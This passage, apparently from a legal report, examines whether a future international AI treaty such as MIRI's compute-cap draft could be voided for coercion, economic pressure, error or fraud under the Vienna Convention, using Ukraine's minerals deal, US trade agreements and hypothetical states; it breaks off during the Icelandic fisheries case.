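# Challenging international AI agreements signed under pressure

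## What is there to contest, and on what grounds?

The law of treaties governs how states make and interpret written agreements with one another, and how those agreements end. Most of its rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (the Vienna Convention), which a United Nations conference adopted in May 1969 and which has been in force since January 1980. Part V of the Convention covers agreements that were defective from the start because someone threatened or deceived a state into signing, or because the state was mistaken about an essential fact. It also covers valid agreements that later events bring to an end.

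No binding agreement between states yet limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). If states do sign one, they may sign it while racing one another, and some may sign because stronger states threatened them with sanctions, a chip embargo or attack. Such a state's chance of later having the agreement set aside depends first on whether it signed a treaty, and then on whether its complaint matches one of the Convention's grounds.

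### Treaties, pledges and dialogues

Under Article 2 of the Convention, a treaty is "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The title doesn't matter, so an "accord" or a "memorandum" can be a treaty. Two or more related documents can also form a single treaty. Most disputes about the definition concern its last element, "governed by international law". International lawyers usually ask whether the states intended to take on legal obligations or to announce a policy that they could drop without breaking the law.

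The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fails an earlier test because it is not an agreement between states. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and no other government took part. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a one-page document in which the companies volunteer to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for later laws to adopt its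 measures.

The Accord gained deadlines after officials met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. Deadlines make the pledges easier to check, but they do not turn the Accord into a treaty, so a company that regretted signing would have nothing to annul under international law, though it could stop complying and accept the political consequences.

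The talks between the United States and China are a closer case, since both sides are states. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Days later, they agreed to a formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed the incident channel among the talks' goals, along with sharing good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), which suggests the channel was not yet running.

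Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts of what they settled do not quite match. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both. Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is vaguer and does not single out military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers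 few results* (2026) found no further detail on what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

A promise to keep talking sets no limit on AI, so no one would have reason to contest it. The understanding on military decisions is harder to dismiss. Because it is unwritten, it falls outside the Convention's definition of a treaty, but under Article 3 an unwritten agreement between states may still have legal force, and under Article 7 a head of state can commit his country without producing any special authority. Two presidents could therefore in principle bind their states orally. Someone would first have to show that they meant to and what they agreed, which looks hard on the public record so far. Until someone does, coercion, error and fraud are irrelevant, because there is no consent to be bound that they could invalidate.

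### A draft with real obligations

An agreement that would seriously raise these questions exists only as a proposal. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a model treaty, called the MIRI draft in this report. MIRI is a research organisation whose position is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning and the full text, and MIRI's *Summary* goes through the fifteen articles in order.

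Its core is a compute cap, a limit on how much calculation may go into training an AI system. The cap is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. Parties may not conduct or permit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them during training. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

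These are low numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The cap would therefore rule out training either model from scratch, and neither is near the frontier today. Existing AI applications could keep running, so the states with the most to lose are those that had planned to build the next generation.

Counting calculations requires knowing where the chips are, and much of the draft is about that. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, has to go into a monitored facility. A Coalition Technical Body tracks the chips, including new ones as they leave the factories, and can pause a training run it finds alarming. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or harder to detect.

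An Executive Council holds authority under the draft, and its first members, possibly its only ones, are the United States and China. The council acts by unanimous consensus, approves short-notice inspections, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto that body's decisions. Other states may join the agreement without getting a seat on the council. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. The draft also sets out a dispute procedure and provides for "protective action" against a dangerous AI project, up to cyber and military attack.

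Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the risks, and would offer security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. If that is not enough, "standard tools such as economic sanctions may apply". They also think a determined coalition could suppress AI development in the states that stay out. So if inducements fail, the plan is for holdout states to sign because refusing would hurt them too much.

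Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which the United States and China begin with joint commitments and limited transparency, then open secure channels between senior officials, and only then negotiate verifiable limits on training. The autumn's diplomacy belongs early on that path, if it belongs there at all, since VOA reported that Trump also used his time in Shenzhen to declare his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

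### Void, voidable, terminated

If states signed the MIRI draft, the starting rule would be Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. This rule is known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a government cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for not performing.

Under Article 42, a state may challenge the validity of a treaty, or of its own consent to one, only on the grounds in the Convention. It may end or leave a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's. The Convention has no general ground for unfair terms or unequal bargaining power, so a state that knowingly accepted a bad deal is still bound by it.

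The Convention separates grounds for invalidity from grounds for termination or withdrawal. Invalidity concerns a flaw in consent at the time of signing. Termination and withdrawal presuppose that consent was valid, and they end the treaty for everyone or release one party for some other reason, such as an exit clause, the agreement of all the parties, a serious breach by another party, or in rare cases a fundamental change of circumstances. A state that gives its 12 months' notice under the MIRI draft accepts that the agreement has bound it up to that day, while a state that pleads coercion denies that it was ever properly bound.

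An invalid treaty is either void or voidable. A void treaty has no legal effect from the start, whatever the parties do afterwards. A voidable treaty is valid until the injured state invokes the defect, which it may choose not to do. Lawyers use the word "voidable" but the Convention does not, though its wording reflects the distinction. A state injured by error or fraud "may invoke" the defect as invalidating its consent, while a treaty procured by unlawful force "is void".

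The distinction matters in practice because of Article 45. Once a state knows the facts, it loses the right to rely on a defect under Articles 46 to 50 if it expressly agrees that the treaty is valid or if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. The rule does not cover Articles 51 to 53. A party to the MIRI draft that discovers it was deceived, but keeps filing its chip reports for three years without protest, may well have forfeited its claim. A state that signed under an unlawful threat of bombardment does not lose its claim under Article 45 by staying silent, which makes sense because the threat may still exist.

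Article 44 allows a state to challenge only certain clauses if the defect is limited to them, provided that they are separable from the rest, the other parties did not regard them as essential, and keeping the rest in force would not be unjust. The table shows where this separability test applies.

| Article | Defect | Effect | Whole treaty or part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | The state consented in breach of its own law on who may make treaties. The breach must be manifest and concern a rule of fundamental importance. | Voidable | Only the affected clauses if they pass the separability test; otherwise the whole |
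| 47 | The representative ignored a specific limit on his authority, and his state had notified the other negotiating states of that limit beforehand. | Voidable | As for Article 46 |
| 48 | Error: the state assumed a fact or situation that did not exist, and the assumption was an essential basis of its consent. The plea fails if the state contributed to the error or had notice of it. | Voidable | As for Article 46 |
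| 49 | Fraud: another negotiating state induced it to sign by fraudulent conduct. | Voidable | The deceived state chooses; a partial challenge must pass the separability test |
| 50 | Corruption: another negotiating state, directly or indirectly, obtained consent by corrupting the representative. | Voidable | As for Article 49 |
| 51 | Coercion of the representative, through acts or threats against that person. | Consent has no legal effect | Whole only |
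| 52 | Coercion of the state, by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter. | Void | Whole only |
| 53 | At its conclusion the treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which the international community of states as a whole accepts no departure. | Void | Whole only |

The first six articles in the table concern one state's consent, and the last two concern the treaty itself. This distinction hardly matters for a bilateral treaty, which cannot continue with only one party. It could matter a great deal for a treaty with fifty parties, where a successful challenge might remove one state or end the agreement for all of them. The table has no row for economic pressure, so a state that signed to escape an embargo has to argue that "force" in Article 52 includes such pressure, or find another ground.

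Under Article 43, a state that succeeds in getting out of a treaty is still bound by any duties it has under international law independently of that treaty.

### Who is bound by these rules

Of the two states that matter most to any frontier AI agreement, China is a party to the Convention and the United States is not. According to the United Nations treaty register, the United States signed it on 24 April 1970 but has never ratified it, and China acceded on 3 September 1997. Just under 120 states are parties in all.

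So the Convention would not govern an AI treaty between the United States and China by its own force. Customary law would govern it instead. Its rules bind states because states follow them as law, whether or not they have joined a treaty that contains them. Articles 4 and 38 of the Convention preserve rules that apply to states independently of it, and its preamble leaves questions that the Convention does not regulate to customary law.

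A lawyer for either government would therefore have to show that the ground in question is also a customary rule, which is not always easy. Cuba, for example, declared when it acceded in 1998 that the Convention essentially codified existing law, above all on invalidity, termination and suspension. One government's declaration proves little about custom, and Cuba had an interest in making this one because it wanted those rules to apply to older treaties it had negotiated "under conditions of inequality". Article 42 raises the same difficulty because, as a treaty provision, it closes the list of grounds only for the Convention's parties. A state outside the Convention could try to argue that custom recognises a further ground, but it would need to find states that accept one.

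Customary law can matter even between two parties to the Vienna Convention. China acceded with a reservation to Article 66, which covers taking disputes over invalidity to court, arbitration or conciliation. Finland, Iceland and Portugal have each declared that they do not consider themselves bound towards any state with such a reservation by the corresponding substantive rules of Part V, which contains the grounds in the table. A plea of coercion or fraud between China and Portugal would therefore have to rest on customary law, and Portugal's declaration expressly leaves duties under general international law intact.

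### States A, B and C

No published legal analysis appears to apply the rules on coercion, error and fraud to an AI agreement. Working out how they would apply therefore means reasoning from the doctrine, which is easier to follow with an invented case.

States A and B lead the world in AI. They negotiate and sign an agreement on the MIRI draft's terms and take the two seats on the Executive Council. State C has no frontier developer but hosts 200,000 advanced chips in its data centres. It stays out at first. A and B then press it to join, and after some months it does, submitting a baseline declaration that lists its chips, facilities and AI projects.

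A and B have good reason to press C. If C's chips are H100-class, it holds 12,500 times the amount that the draft allows outside a monitored facility. Those chips would be worth about $6 billion at the draft's 2025 prices. If each one sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in training, a reasonable working figure for an H100, together they would pass the 10^24 cap in about three and a half hours. An agreement without C would leave a large gap, and A and B know this when they decide how hard to push.

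Two years later, a new government in C wants its data centres back. It might complain that A and B threatened its economy, or that a warship off its coast pressured it into signing. It might say that everyone at the signing misjudged what AI trained below the cap could do, or that A had a hidden facility all along. The legal ground and its effect depend on which complaint C makes. If A, like the United States, never ratified the Vienna Convention, C's case against A also has to rest on customary international law.

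The order in which the three states signed also matters. Article 49 requires the fraud to have been committed by another "negotiating State", which Article 2 defines as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. A and B did, but C only joined later, so the article's wording more clearly covers a lie that A told C than a false baseline declaration that C gave A.

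## Do export controls, tariffs or fear of falling behind make a treaty void?

If State C signed to escape an embargo, its lawyers would need to show that "force" in Article 52 of the Vienna Convention includes severe economic pressure. The states that negotiated the convention disagreed on this point, and both sides still cite the resulting compromise.

### How economic pressure stayed out of Article 52

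Delegates from 103 countries took up the draft Convention in Vienna in March 1968, according to the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that had written the draft. Its article on coercion mentioned only the threat or use of force. Afghanistan proposed adding the words "including economic or political pressure", and eighteen other states joined it. The United Nations record of the committee stage lists Algeria, Bolivia, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Kenya, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia among them. Western states opposed the change and maintained that "force" meant only armed force, according to Ding's *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026).

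The committee debated the article on 2 and 3 May, then postponed a decision at the Netherlands' suggestion so that delegations could work out a separate declaration in private. On 7 May it approved the Dutch text of the declaration without a formal vote. The nineteen states dropped their amendment on economic pressure only once they had the declaration, so the conference never voted the amendment down. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) describes the amendment's opponents as a minority.

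The committee did adopt a different change to the same article that day. By 49 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, it replaced "the principles of the Charter" with "the principles of international law embodied in the Charter". Seventeen of the nineteen states voted in favour, and Iran and Pakistan abstained. The new words do not mention economic pressure, but lawyers who favour a broad reading of Article 52 now rely on them heavily. The committee also rejected, by 55 votes to 2, a proposal to let a state rely on the article only if the UN had received a report of the threat and failed to stop it. State C would therefore not lose its case merely because it kept quiet at the time.

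The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties adopted its *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* by 102 votes to none, with four abstentions. Just Security attributes the abstentions to states that had resisted any express mention of economic or political pressure. The declaration deplores the treaties that states have had to sign under pressure in the past. It also "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure by any state to coerce another into concluding a treaty, in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. It does not make such a treaty void or attach any other consequence. The delegates put it in the conference's Final Act, the formal record of the proceedings, and did not change the text of the Convention.

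### Should severe pressure count anyway?

The argument for a wider reading goes back to Hersch Lauterpacht, who first drafted a coercion rule for the International Law Commission. According to Just Security, he thought the line between physical force and other coercion was rather flexible. If a state starved a country into submission by cutting off its imports or its access to the sea, he regarded that as physical compulsion, even without bombing.

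The amended wording gives this view some textual support. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, and most lawyers read it as limited to armed force. But Article 52 refers to the "principles of international law embodied in" the Charter, which may include more than Article 2(4). Those principles arguably include the ban on intervention, under which a state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to join a treaty is plainly such a matter, so an embargo meant to force a state to sign could breach that ban.

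Just Security also relies on the declaration. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the context for interpreting a treaty includes any instrument that parties made in connection with its conclusion and that the others accepted as related to it. If the declaration qualifies, anyone interpreting "force" has to take account of a near-unanimous condemnation of economic coercion. Drawing on the international lawyer Olivier Corten, Just Security argues that such coercion voids a treaty only in exceptionally grave cases, where its effects are comparable to those of military force. Ordinary hard bargaining would not void a treaty under this test.

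Stronger powers also imposed "unequal treaties" on East Asian states in the nineteenth century. Ding's examples include the Treaty of Nanking of 1842, in which Britain made China cede Hong Kong, open ports to foreign trade and grant foreigners legal privileges. Japan accepted the Treaty of Kanagawa in 1854, and in 1876 it imposed the Treaty of Ganghwa on Korea. China and Korea lost the power to set their own tariffs, and most-favoured-nation clauses extended any concession made to one Western power to the rest. Ding argues that tariff threats and control of supply chains now give strong states similar leverage, but that the legal test for coercion is still military force.

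The history of these treaties gives weaker support than it seems to. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking by winning a war, and the other treaties often followed naval threats, so even a narrow reading of Article 52 would void treaties obtained that way today. The old treaties show why the law rejects armed coercion, but their one-sided terms do not strengthen a case under the Convention. The drafters also did not intend to reopen the old treaties. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, records a complaint from the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) that the International Law Commission had dismissed retroactive effect in its commentary.

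The text of Article 52 supplies a stronger reply, because it requires both a threat or use of force and a violation of the Charter's principles. The phrase about principles separates lawful force from unlawful force, and it is hard to see how it could turn other kinds of pressure into force. A state that breaks the ban on intervention through its trade policy commits a wrong and may owe compensation, but the treaty it obtained stays valid.

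The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. If "force" already covered economic pressure, the nineteen states had little need for their amendment and made a poor trade when they gave it up for a non-binding declaration. A defender of the wide reading can answer that they only wanted to make the meaning explicit. The declaration also names military pressure, which Article 52 already covers, so it cannot simply be a list of what the article leaves out. Still, the most natural account of what happened in Vienna is that the conference condemned military, political and economic pressure but made only military pressure a ground for voiding a treaty.

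Just Security acknowledges that commentators generally take the narrow view, and Ding calls the article's scope "notoriously narrow". Neither cites a case in which a court annulled a treaty for economic pressure alone. The lack of a precedent would weaken a challenge most in a case against the United States, because that case would depend on customary law. The 102 votes help to show what states believed in 1969, but a rule becomes customary only if states also act on that belief.

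### Ukraine's minerals

In early 2025 the United States pressed Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth while Ukraine was fighting off a Russian invasion. According to a Just Security article written before the two governments signed a deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded on 12 February that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy immediately sign an agreement giving the United States 50 per cent ownership of Ukraine's rare earth minerals. Zelenskyy refused. The next version would have given the United States the entire financial interest in a fund that Ukraine would have to fill with resource revenues until it reached $500 billion.

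American officials reportedly threatened to cut off Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's military relied on. In early March the United States halted promised military aid and stopped sharing intelligence. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared this to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. Later drafts included demands for half of Ukraine's future revenues from state-owned resources, and then for repayment of past aid with 4 per cent interest. Just Security concedes that some of the pressure may have been meant to push Ukraine towards a peace deal with Russia, which makes it harder to tie to the minerals.

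The United States and Ukraine signed their minerals agreement on 30 April 2025, on better terms for Ukraine than the drafts had suggested. *Five Concerns Over US-Ukraine Minerals Deal*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that Ukraine had successfully resisted the US attempt to secure $500 billion in mineral deposits. *US-Ukraine Mineral Resources Agreement*, from the Vienna economics institute wiiw, calls the result a considerable achievement. But Kılavuz's *Coercion and Consequences* argues that the threat to suspend military aid brought a reluctant Ukraine back to negotiations and left the agreement's validity "highly questionable".

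This is about as strong a case as there could be on the wide reading. A state that loses weapons and intelligence during an invasion can also lose territory or cease to exist, so the effects may well be comparable to those of an attack. On the narrow reading the claim fails, because a state that withdraws its help has not used force, even if it had promised the help. CEPA points out that in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 the United States also promised not to coerce Ukraine economically. Breaking that promise might support a separate complaint, but it would not turn the pressure into armed force.

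Just Security also argues that Article 52 could still apply even if "force" means only armed force, because the United States exploited Russia's unlawful use of it. The article does not say who must have used the force. If State A threatens to invade State B unless B signs a treaty with State C, it would be odd for the treaty to be valid merely because C made no threat itself. Kirsten Schmalenbach, a leading commentator on the Convention, holds that Article 52 does not cover a state that exploits another's unlawful force. Just Security replies that no delegate in the drafting debates ruled out applying it to such a state, and that several linked the article to the duty not to recognise gains from unlawful force.

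The invasion example is persuasive because A uses its threat to get that particular treaty, whereas Russia did not invade Ukraine to secure minerals for the United States. If a war were enough to void a treaty, a state under attack could hardly make a secure agreement with anyone, even the allies who arm it, since it would sign every agreement under the pressure of the war. Article 52 requires that force "procured" the treaty, which seems to mean more than creating the opportunity for it. Just Security itself says that any final judgement depends on proof that Russia's force caused Ukraine to accept.

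Ukraine's earlier conduct complicates that proof. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes that Zelenskyy himself offered partners a special agreement on critical resources in his "Victory plan" of October 2024, and concludes that the doubts under Article 52 "seem to be off the table". Just Security fairly answers that an early offer falls far short of consent to the final terms, but the offer still makes it easier for the United States to argue that Ukraine wanted some version of the deal. Nor has Ukraine behaved like a state seeking to escape the deal, since wiiw reports first steps towards ratification and implementation. Those steps would not make the treaty valid if it were void under Article 52.

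### The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia

The American trade agreements of 2025 involved economic pressure but no war. *The Trump Administration's Trade Policy and the International Trading System* (Dunoff and Pollack, 2025) describes the pressure. On 2 April Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on imports from nearly everywhere and higher "reciprocal" rates, from 11 to 50 per cent, for 57 economies. A week later he suspended the higher rates for most partners to allow time for negotiations, and letters to major partners then threatened punitive tariffs if the talks failed. By the end of July, partners with a deal faced rates of 10 to 20 per cent, while Switzerland, which had no deal, faced 39 per cent. The White House had already called tariffs a "powerful, proven source of leverage".

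Dunoff and Pollack find that the early deals, with partners including Japan, Vietnam and the European Union, were not meant to be legally binding. Without a binding commitment, the EU has nothing to annul, even though an analysis from WITA, a Washington trade association, calls its deal the result of economic coercion.

The agreements that Trump announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 look much more like treaties. Most provisions set out what "Malaysia shall" or "Cambodia shall" do. According to Ding, the United States spares a country's exports from its restrictions if that country applies US-aligned tariffs to Chinese exports. Cambodia promises not to contest certain American tax measures on exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the United States accepts almost no matching restraint. Malaysia's version of the clause binds both sides. Cambodia must also act against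 "unfair practices" by companies on its territory that are owned or controlled by third countries, but only in ways "consistent with its sovereign interests".

Ding considers several ways to challenge such an agreement. Some clauses may conflict with WTO law, and it is doubtful whether a member can sign away its right to bring a WTO dispute. That might defeat the clause without affecting the rest of the agreement. A claim that the agreement breaches a peremptory norm looks unpromising, because unequal trade terms don't clearly violate any of the norms on the International Law Commission's list. Ding also accepts that Article 52, as usually read, does not cover tariffs.

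The wide reading would probably not help Malaysia or Cambodia. A tariff on exports can close factories and slow a country's growth, but that is hard to compare with an invasion or a starvation blockade. Ding, writing in January 2026, reports no attempt by either government to have its agreement set aside, and discusses what "later" administrations might do.

### Cutting off State C's chips

The MIRI draft would use similar leverage. Scher and colleagues list export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs, as well as sanctions and visa bans. The chip controls could have a strong effect because a few suppliers dominate production.

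Suppose A and B, which control those suppliers, tell State C that it will get no more chips, spare parts or chip-making equipment until it joins. C's 200,000 chips keep running, but customers move to countries with newer hardware, and after a year C signs. On the narrow reading, C has no case under Article 52, because A and B only refused to sell. If an earlier trade treaty entitled C to the chips, C could claim for the breach of that treaty, but its consent to the AI agreement would remain valid.

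C would very likely lose on the wide reading too. Its data centres would age and its companies would suffer, but its population would still have food, power and medicine. That is closer to Malaysia's position than to Ukraine's. The result could change if A and B also cut off fuel, medical supplies and access to international payments, and people began to die. C could then invoke Lauterpacht's starvation example and argue that the effects matched those of an armed attack. Most commentators would still disagree, but the argument would be serious. If A and B sent warships to stop other countries' deliveries, C could argue directly that it faced armed force.

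A and B would have a further defence of the chip embargo. The declaration condemns pressure that a state applies "in order to coerce" another into a treaty, but the MIRI draft restricts chips partly because its supporters consider unmonitored chips dangerous. A and B could say that they would withhold chips from C even if they did not care whether C signed. They could not say that so easily about a visa ban or a freeze on C's bank accounts. C would therefore have a stronger complaint under the declaration against these general sanctions, although the declaration would still not make the treaty void.

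The minerals agreement is the closer precedent if C is already under attack. If a neighbour, State D, has invaded C, and A and B offer protection only if C signs, C could use Just Security's argument about exploiting a third state's force. The same objection about causation would apply, unless C could show that D was attacking to make it sign.

### A race with no one to blame

C can name the states that cut off its chips, but A and B may have felt just as little freedom when they made the agreement with each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If a government believes this, it cannot safely stop alone. If it also believes that the race could end in catastrophe, it may feel that it has to sign whatever its rival will accept.

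Imagine that A signs because its analysts correctly report that B is about to overtake it. Two years later A regrets the terms and says that it had no real choice. B never demanded anything and was only training its own models. A cannot rely on Article 52, because nobody threatened or used force. Just Security's argument about third states loosens the rule about who used the force, but someone must still have used it. Even the declaration, which is worded much more broadly, condemns only pressure by a state that aims to coerce another, and B was not trying to coerce A.

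The other grounds of invalidity do not cover an accurate fear of a rival either. A frightening intelligence briefing does not coerce A's representative. A might plead error if B's lead did not exist, or fraud if B had faked it, but neither applies if the lead is real.

This result makes practical sense. Rivals often agree to limit weapons because each fears what the other will build. If that fear invalidated consent, either side could disown an arms-control treaty the day after signing it, which would make the treaties that states need most especially insecure.

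A state can still use a race to put pressure on another state. Suppose state A starts an enormous training run and tells state B that it will stop only if B signs. This is deliberate political pressure and fits the declaration's wording reasonably well, but A has not threatened force. If A adds that it will use the finished system to attack B's power grid, B can argue that this is a threat of force.

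## When does a threat of armed force make a treaty void?

Until the twentieth century, a state that signed a treaty under threat of invasion was bound by it. War was a lawful way to settle disputes, and jurists thought peace would be impossible without this rule. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, cites the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who reasoned that if a losing state could disown its promises, its enemy would have no reason to negotiate and would fight until it had destroyed the loser. Hugo Grotius had earlier doubted whether the winner of an unjust war could keep his gains with a clear conscience, but he still thought the treaty bound the loser.

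The old reasoning for upholding coerced treaties assumed that war was lawful. In the Pact of Paris of 1928, which sixty-two countries eventually ratified, states renounced war as a way of settling disputes. If State X may not attack State Y, it is hard to see why Y should be bound by a promise it made only to avoid the attack. The issue became urgent in 1931, when Japan occupied Manchuria and forced China to give it up. The United States announced that it would not recognise changes made in breach of the Pact, and in 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties obtained that way. The Munich Agreement of 1938 then weakened the argument that a coerced treaty at least brings peace. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, and within six months Germany had also taken Bohemia and Moravia.

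After the UN Charter banned the threat or use of force between states in 1945, lawyers mostly argued about what should happen to a coerced treaty. Hersch Lauterpacht proposed in 1953 that it be void. His successors as the International Law Commission's rapporteurs, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, preferred to let the coerced state decide whether to keep it. The Commission sided with Lauterpacht, and the Vienna conference wrote his view into Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

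### Threats, and force that the Charter allows

A state that relies on Article 52 has to show that someone used or threatened force, that this violated the principles of the UN Charter, and that it brought about the treaty. "Force" is usually read to mean armed force.

A threat need not be carried out. Rasmussen reports that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, held that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would itself be unlawful. The court also accepted that a state that is able and willing to use nuclear weapons as a deterrent is not necessarily making an unlawful threat. So State A does not threaten State C merely by owning a navy that could shell C's ports. A does threaten C if its ambassador says the navy will shell them unless C joins the AI agreement. It is harder to say whether A is making a threat if its warship appears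 off C's coast in the week the talks stall and nobody mentions it.

The Charter allows force that the Security Council has authorised, and force in self-defence against an armed attack if the response is necessary and proportionate. Article 52 does not void treaties obtained through either kind of force. Urbanová (2025), in *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation*, gives the example of the 1995 Dayton agreement, which followed NATO's military involvement in Bosnia. Most observers considered that involvement lawful because the Council had authorised it.

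Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this gives a state that has been attacked. Yoram Dinstein and Serena Forlati, both cited by Rasmussen, hold that Article 52 invalidates only treaties that an aggressor imposes on its victim. Rasmussen replies that the article does not mention aggressors or victims, so if a state goes beyond necessary and proportionate defence, the peace terms it obtains could be void. Rasmussen's reading fits the wording better, and it gives the defender a reason to stay within those limits.

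Article 75 preserves any obligation in relation to a treaty that an aggressor incurs through measures taken against its aggression in conformity with the Charter. An aggressor that has to disarm after such measures therefore cannot use the Convention's rules on consent to escape that obligation. The article does not protect terms won by force that breaches the Charter, even if they are imposed on the state that started the war.

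Breaking a compute cap is not in itself aggression. If A bombed C's data centres over a forbidden training run and then made C sign stricter terms, Article 75 would help A only if C had committed aggression and the bombing complied with the Charter. Whether a state may ever strike before an attack begins is disputed.

### How much must the force have mattered?

Article 52 applies only if the threat or use of force "procured" the treaty, and the Convention does not define that word. A treaty that the parties would have signed anyway should remain valid. Beyond that, commentators disagree about what "procured" means.

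There is little support for the strictest reading, under which a treaty is void only if force was the sole reason a state consented. Governments usually have several reasons for signing, so almost no treaty would be void under this reading. According to Najandimanesh's 2026 article *Bombs for Bargains*, the International Law Commission rejected it. *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a legal commentary on the Convention, likewise holds that coercion need not be the sole reason for consent.

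Some authorities come close to requiring that the state had no choice but to sign. Lauterpacht wrote of a state reduced to such "impotence" that it could not resist the pressure to sign. In 1955 a Dutch court refused to apply a 1938 German-Czechoslovak treaty on nationality because Czechoslovakia could not have escaped the German duress. An arbitral tribunal reasoned similarly in 1982, when the oil company Aminoil claimed that Kuwait had coerced it into an agreement, and held that the pressure had not taken away the company's freedom of choice. As Urbanová acknowledges, that case concerned economic pressure on a company, so it is a weak guide to how a threat of bombing affects a state.

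Mark Villiger, who wrote a leading commentary on the Convention, uses a but-for test, under which a treaty is void if the state would not have concluded it without the force. Urbanová presents this as the broader approach and links it to another purpose of Article 52, to stop states from profiting from unlawful force. The attacker would profit even if the victim still had some choice.

Rasmussen considers but-for causation necessary but not sufficient. Suppose State X invades State Y, the war ends in stalemate, and both armies withdraw. Years later, the two governments settle their border with concessions on each side. There would have been no settlement without the invasion, but neither side signed under threat of force, so the but-for test alone is too broad. Rasmussen would therefore also ask how directly the use of force led to the treaty. He borrows this from the law on compensation,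 where the ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a wrongful act and an injury. The analogy is imperfect, because a court may have good reasons to limit compensation that do not apply when it decides whether a treaty is valid.

On this view, a treaty can be harder to challenge if time passes between the threat and the signing. If A withdraws its warship, drops its threat and negotiates with C for two more years, C will find it harder to argue that the ship made it sign. Rasmussen would look at how long the calm lasted and how stable it was, whether troops had left, whether the violence might resume, and what the treaty contains.

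Najandimanesh instead proposes asking whether unlawful force had a "decisive influence" on consent, even if there were other causes. He maintains that the International Law Commission also rejected a strict but-for test, although Villiger's commentary adopts one. His standard is not entirely consistent, since he also writes that force may be enough if it "materially shapes" acceptance, which sounds easier to prove.

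These differences would matter most if C faced both economic and military pressure. Suppose A and B cut off C's chip supply and also threaten to shell its main port, and C signs within days. Cabinet papers later show that the chip embargo alone would have made C sign the same text. C's challenge to the treaty would fail under a but-for test and under Rasmussen's stricter test. It might succeed under the decisive-influence test if the papers also show that the ministers acted because of the threat to the port.

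The but-for test gives an uncomfortable result here, because A and B could protect a treaty obtained by threats of bombardment simply by adding enough lawful economic pressure. Najandimanesh's test avoids this but leaves more to a court's judgement. The problem is quite likely to arise under an agreement like the MIRI draft, since A and B could use both protective action and sanctions.

### Iceland and the Royal Navy

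The ICJ stated the rule on coerced treaties in *Fisheries Jurisdiction* in 1973 but did not choose between these tests. Iceland set a 12-mile fishery limit in 1958, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to oppose it. The two governments then reached an agreement through an exchange of notes. When Britain later took Iceland to court, Iceland complained that the exchange had taken place under "extremely difficult circumstances", referring to the navy's use of force.

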